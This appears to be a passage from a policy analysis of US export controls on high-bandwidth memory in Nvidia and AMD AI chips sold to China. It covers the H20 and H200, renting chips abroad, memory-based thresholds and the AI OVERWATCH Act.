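BIS wrote the memory rule partly to slow Chinese chipmaking. The H20 and H200 do not defeat that aim, because their memory stacks arrive bonded into a package with an Nvidia processor and would be expensive to remove. The last 7 million Samsung stacks that Chinese firms bought before the rule took effect were probably worth over $1 billion, or more than $140 each. A buyer who stripped $10,000 H20s for their memory would pay about $1,700 per stack and destroy the working processor in each H20.

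Other companies did use mounted memory to get around the rule. In late 2024 and early 2025, according to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese firms reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that customers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis judges that the practice has stopped, because the firms' revenues have returned to normal. Grunewald and Akula think the incentive remains, since foreign HBM is much better than Chinese HBM and more plentiful.

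Nvidia's sales therefore do not supply China's chipmakers with memory. They do undercut the memory rule's other aim, which was to limit the computing available to Chinese AI companies.

### Huawei's revenue and American software

David Sacks and other defenders reply that the sales take revenue away from Huawei, which the memory rule also holds back, and keep Chinese developers on American software.

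The argument that Nvidia's sales take revenue from Huawei is weak while Huawei cannot meet demand. If the leaked DeepSeek transcript is accurate, Huawei delivered only 16,000 of the 200,000 chips that DeepSeek wanted. With that much unmet demand, Huawei would lose no sales when one customer bought an H200 instead. It would start to lose sales once CXMT made enough HBM for Huawei to meet demand, which could take several years.

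The software argument is stronger, because programmers are forming lasting habits now, though Beijing has been steering companies towards Chinese chips for inference anyway. Congress treats the matter as open. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to report, among other things, on whether China "would cease or reduce its efforts" to make its own AI chips if its companies could buy American ones.

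### What buyers could use instead

Under US regulations, a controlled product has "foreign availability" if a comparable one is for sale from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that Huawei's 910C did not meet the quantity requirement, because Huawei had parts for only about a million. The institute also reported that the 910C reached roughly 60% of the H100's performance at inference. Huawei still falls far short on quantity in 2026.

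China also has many older Nvidia chips. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old might do inference at 60% to 70% of the speed of a current one. DeepSeek's R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, a comparable reasoning model, and Somala reasons that with a 30-fold advantage in software efficiency, China could do twice as much inference as the United States on a fifteenth of the hardware.

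That calculation is too generous to China. DeepSeek released R1 openly, so American companies can copy its methods, and some of the 27-fold difference may reflect OpenAI's profit margin. Better software also raises the output of every H20, so it isn't a reason for Washington to worry less about the chips.

Cards without HBM are the alternative buyers have actually chosen. The table compares the total memory bandwidth each group of chips would provide. It assumes that all of AMD's licensed chips are MI325Xs and that the RTX Pro 5500 runs just below 1,400 GB/s.

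| Chips | Number | Total memory bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H20s sold before the April 2025 licence requirement | about 1.4 million | 5.6 |
| H200s and MI325Xs licensed by May 2026 | 879,868 | 4.6 |
| H200s delivered by late October 2026 | 80,000–89,000 | about 0.4 |
| RTX Pro 5500s ordered by three Chinese companies | more than 3 million | about 4.2 |
| RTX Pro 5500s if Nvidia fills 5–10% of those orders | 150,000–300,000 | 0.2–0.4 |

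If Nvidia filled every order, the cards would bring almost as much memory bandwidth into China as all the licensed H200s and MI325Xs combined. If it filled only 5% to 10% of the orders, the cards would still bring in roughly as much as the H200s it delivered.

These totals make the card look better than it is. A buyer needs about 3.4 RTX Pro 5500s to equal one H200's bandwidth, and they cost about $39,000, roughly 45% more than the H200's $27,000. A large model also has to run across many cards, which lose time exchanging data, so answers are slower. The cards are still a substitute, so a ban on HBM chips would raise the cost of inference in China without stopping it.

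Chinese-made HBM will not make up the shortfall soon. CXMT is developing third-generation HBM, but Grunewald and Akula put the company three to four years behind the leading makers. They cite an analysis finding that CXMT has probably bought enough foreign equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it will struggle to expand output or move to newer generations.

### Renting chips abroad

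A Chinese company can use HBM without importing it by renting processors in another country's data centre. The November 2026 BIS rule restricts this by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators already serving these companies have 90 days to get a licence.

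The threshold is based on computing power and doesn't cover memory. It allows about 760 H200s per data centre. At the inference speed vLLM reached on DeepSeek's models, 2,200 tokens a second per chip, they would generate about 1.7 million tokens a second, enough to serve some 80,000 people at once at 20 tokens a second each. But the same chips would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run, which took less than two months on 2,048 H800s.

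The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so a developer cannot easily assemble a training cluster from several small sites. Inference can run at unlinked sites because each one can answer its own users. A Chinese company could presumably run a large chatbot service by renting just under the limit at each of several unlinked sites. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees.

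Renting will still become harder. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also makes operators check who ultimately owns their customers. Kasanmascheff (2026) explained in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a data centre can need a licence even for chips it already has, if it starts using them to supply a Chinese company with large amounts of computing. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, mainly affects Chinese companies that train models abroad. This fits Tencent's remark that its next model would suffer more than its cloud business.

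### Beijing's refusals

Because Beijing has blocked most H200 imports, the licences have had little effect on China's memory supply. McGuire warned in December 2025 that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. By late October 2026 Nvidia had delivered about 3% of that many chips.

Beijing kept restricting imports throughout the year after Washington approved a much better chip than the H20. This counts against McGuire's view that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Beijing may now be holding out for Blackwell chips, but a wish to protect Huawei or a fear of depending on American supplies would explain its behaviour more simply.

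The refusals do not apply to the H20s that arrived before the summer of 2025, which hold most of the HBM that China has received in licensed or unrestricted Nvidia chips. Washington also cannot count on the refusals continuing. Beijing can change its import policy in a day, and two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

### Why the H200 is a different case

Until April 2025, a Chinese company could buy an H20 with 96 GB of fast HBM without any official reviewing the sale. The replies do not refute this version of the gap argument. Buyers had substitutes, but they were slower or scarcer, and no import limit applied until the summer of 2025.

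The processor controls worked for the H200 as BIS had described, and a memory threshold would not have added to BIS's power to refuse a licence. The government's willingness to approve licences changed in December 2025.

Washington could have fixed the H20 problem with a better measurement, but undoing the H200 approval requires the administration to reverse its decision or Congress to override it. McGuire also expected Chinese companies to use the H200 mainly for training, where its computing power matters as much as its memory. The H200 is therefore not a memory loophole, even though each one contains 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States bans China from buying separately.

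### HBM that American buyers also want

Exports to China can also take memory from American companies. The three big manufacturers have shifted production from ordinary DRAM to HBM and still cannot meet demand. AI Frontiers reports that DRAM prices rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely for this reason. It also reports that HBM now accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

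The Institute for Progress made the same objection to the H20. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to an H100 or a Blackwell chip. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The objection is stronger for the H200 because Nvidia also uses its HBM3E in Blackwell chips, whereas the original H20 used the older HBM3. It applies least to H200s that Nvidia already had in stock, because their memory could no longer go into other chips.

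The certification that protects American buyers under the January 2026 rule does not cover memory. An exporter could therefore use scarce HBM for Chinese orders and still sign truthfully, as long as none of its existing American orders arrived late.

### Limits that would close the gap

The Institute for Progress suggested two possible rules to BIS. BIS could restrict every data-centre chip sold with HBM that it already controls when sold separately, or it could control processors by memory bandwidth as well as by TPP and performance density. The institute thought the first would be simpler, because BIS could reuse its existing definitions, and the second would be easier to update.

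The ease of updating thresholds has also helped exporters. In April 2025 the reported limit was 1,400 GB/s, and nine months later BIS offered case-by-case review up to 6,500 GB/s. The two numbers had different legal effects, but the change shows how far officials can move a threshold without a vote in Congress.

The table applies several possible limits to the chips that matter most. The 90 GB capacity limit is only an illustration.

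| Chip | Any controlled HBM mounted | Bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | Bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s or more | Capacity above 90 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, H200, MI325X | Caught | Caught | Passes | Caught |
| H100 | Caught | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| B300 (Blackwell) | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Passes | Passes, presumably | Passes | Passes |

A limit on capacity alone is the easiest to design around. Nvidia could sell a chip with 89 GB of very fast memory, which would be excellent at decode for a model that fits on it. A limit on bandwidth alone would permit chips with large amounts of slow memory, which are less of a worry for decode but still useful for prefill, the job Huawei designed its 950PR for. Requiring chips to stay under both limits would prevent both workarounds. To also cover the RTX Pro 5500, BIS would have to set the capacity limit below the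 card's 84 GB, which would restrict many ordinary graphics cards unless BIS exempted them.

Grunewald and Akula suggest allowing exports up to the level of the best chips that China can make for itself in quantity. They describe the 910C's memory bandwidth as comparable to the H100's 3.35 TB/s, so this principle would rule out both the H20 and the H200 on memory. A stricter reading would count only chips with Chinese-made HBM, which would lower the limit further.

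Limits on individual chips don't restrict how many a buyer can order. To do that, BIS would have to cap the total memory it licenses. A cap of 10 million GB a year, for example, would allow about 71,000 H200s, 39,000 MI325Xs or 104,000 H20s. The January 2026 rule caps total TPP instead, which is a poor proxy for memory. For every 1,000 TPP, an H200 has 9 GB of HBM, an MI325X 12 GB and an H20 41 GB. Any quota counted in TPP, including the November threshold for data centres abroad, therefore allows the most memory on chips with a lot of memory relative to their TPP, the kind best suited to inference.

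### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may soon put a memory threshold into law. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks introduced on 30 April with co-sponsors from both parties, would require a licence to sell China any data-centre chip that reaches one of these levels:

- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

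Intel gave its Chinese customers the same three numbers in April 2025. The bill would put into law limits that the government had previously set only in private letters to companies.

The bill also bans the strongest chips outright, regardless of their memory. The ban applies to chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and to those with a performance density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. For chips that went on the market after 1 January 2026, the limits on computing power are much lower.

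| Chip | Licence required | Banned outright |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Yes, because of its memory bandwidth | No |
| H200 | Yes | No |
| MI325X | Yes | No, unless its logic silicon covers less than about 996 mm² |
| B30A | Yes | Probably, as a chip new to the market |
| B300 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Depends on whether it counts as a data-centre chip | Depends on the same question |

A new chip with the H20's computing power and die size would escape the ban, however fast its memory. The ban covers new chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of at least 1.6, but this chip's TPP would be only 2,368. It also covers new chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2, but this chip's density would be only 2.9. The bill closes the H20 gap by requiring a licence for such a chip, but a future administration could grant one.

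The bill would make licences much harder to get. It would cancel all existing licences for these chips, including Nvidia's to ship nearly 500,000 more H200s and AMD's for about 300,000 chips. Commerce would then have to refuse every application until two weeks after it had sent Congress a national AI strategy. It could not issue general licences, and it would have to show two congressional committees each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. Under the House text, Congress could block a sale by joint resolution during that time. The licence requirement would also cover transfers inside China, so the H200s stored in Hong Kong might become hard to sell.

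The bill would require Commerce to certify, for every licence, that the sale would not reduce Americans' supply of these chips or of their main components, "such as high-bandwidth memory". This would close the gap in the January rule and make the government, instead of the exporter, responsible for the assurance. Because HBM makers are sold out, officials might be unable to certify this honestly. But the bill does not define how large an effect on supply would count, so a less strict official could still approve the sale.

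The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but the defence bill that the House later passed had no comparable provisions. Banks got the measure into the Senate's defence bill in July. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to put it in the final package, Eastland of Bloomberg reported. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but both houses still have to pass this package and the president has to sign it.

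Accounts of the final version differ on how long the ban would last. Eastland describes it as lasting at least 18 months, which matches the July summary in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe it as permanent in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and the House text from June sets no end date. The final version also limits Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

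Nvidia has led the opposition to this kind of law. In 2025, with White House support, it lobbied Congress to drop Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying advanced chips. Huang called that bill "detrimental" to the United States. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he told Banks that he did not recall the remark and said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Industry groups also objected that the technology a companion bill would require for tracking exported chips was untested and might not work. Nvidia weakened that objection days before the hearing by telling some overseas cloud companies to install its own tracking software.

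The administration has less reason to resist this time. Banks's office says the bill would put Trump's existing policy into law, and Trump has repeatedly opposed selling Blackwell chips to China. The ban does match his policy, but the licence provisions go well beyond it, because they would cancel the H200 approvals and let Congress examine any new ones. Opponents can also fairly object that the thresholds would be too rigid. Commerce could not change them until two years after it delivered its strategy, even if Chinese memory makers caught up sooner or chip designers found another way around them.
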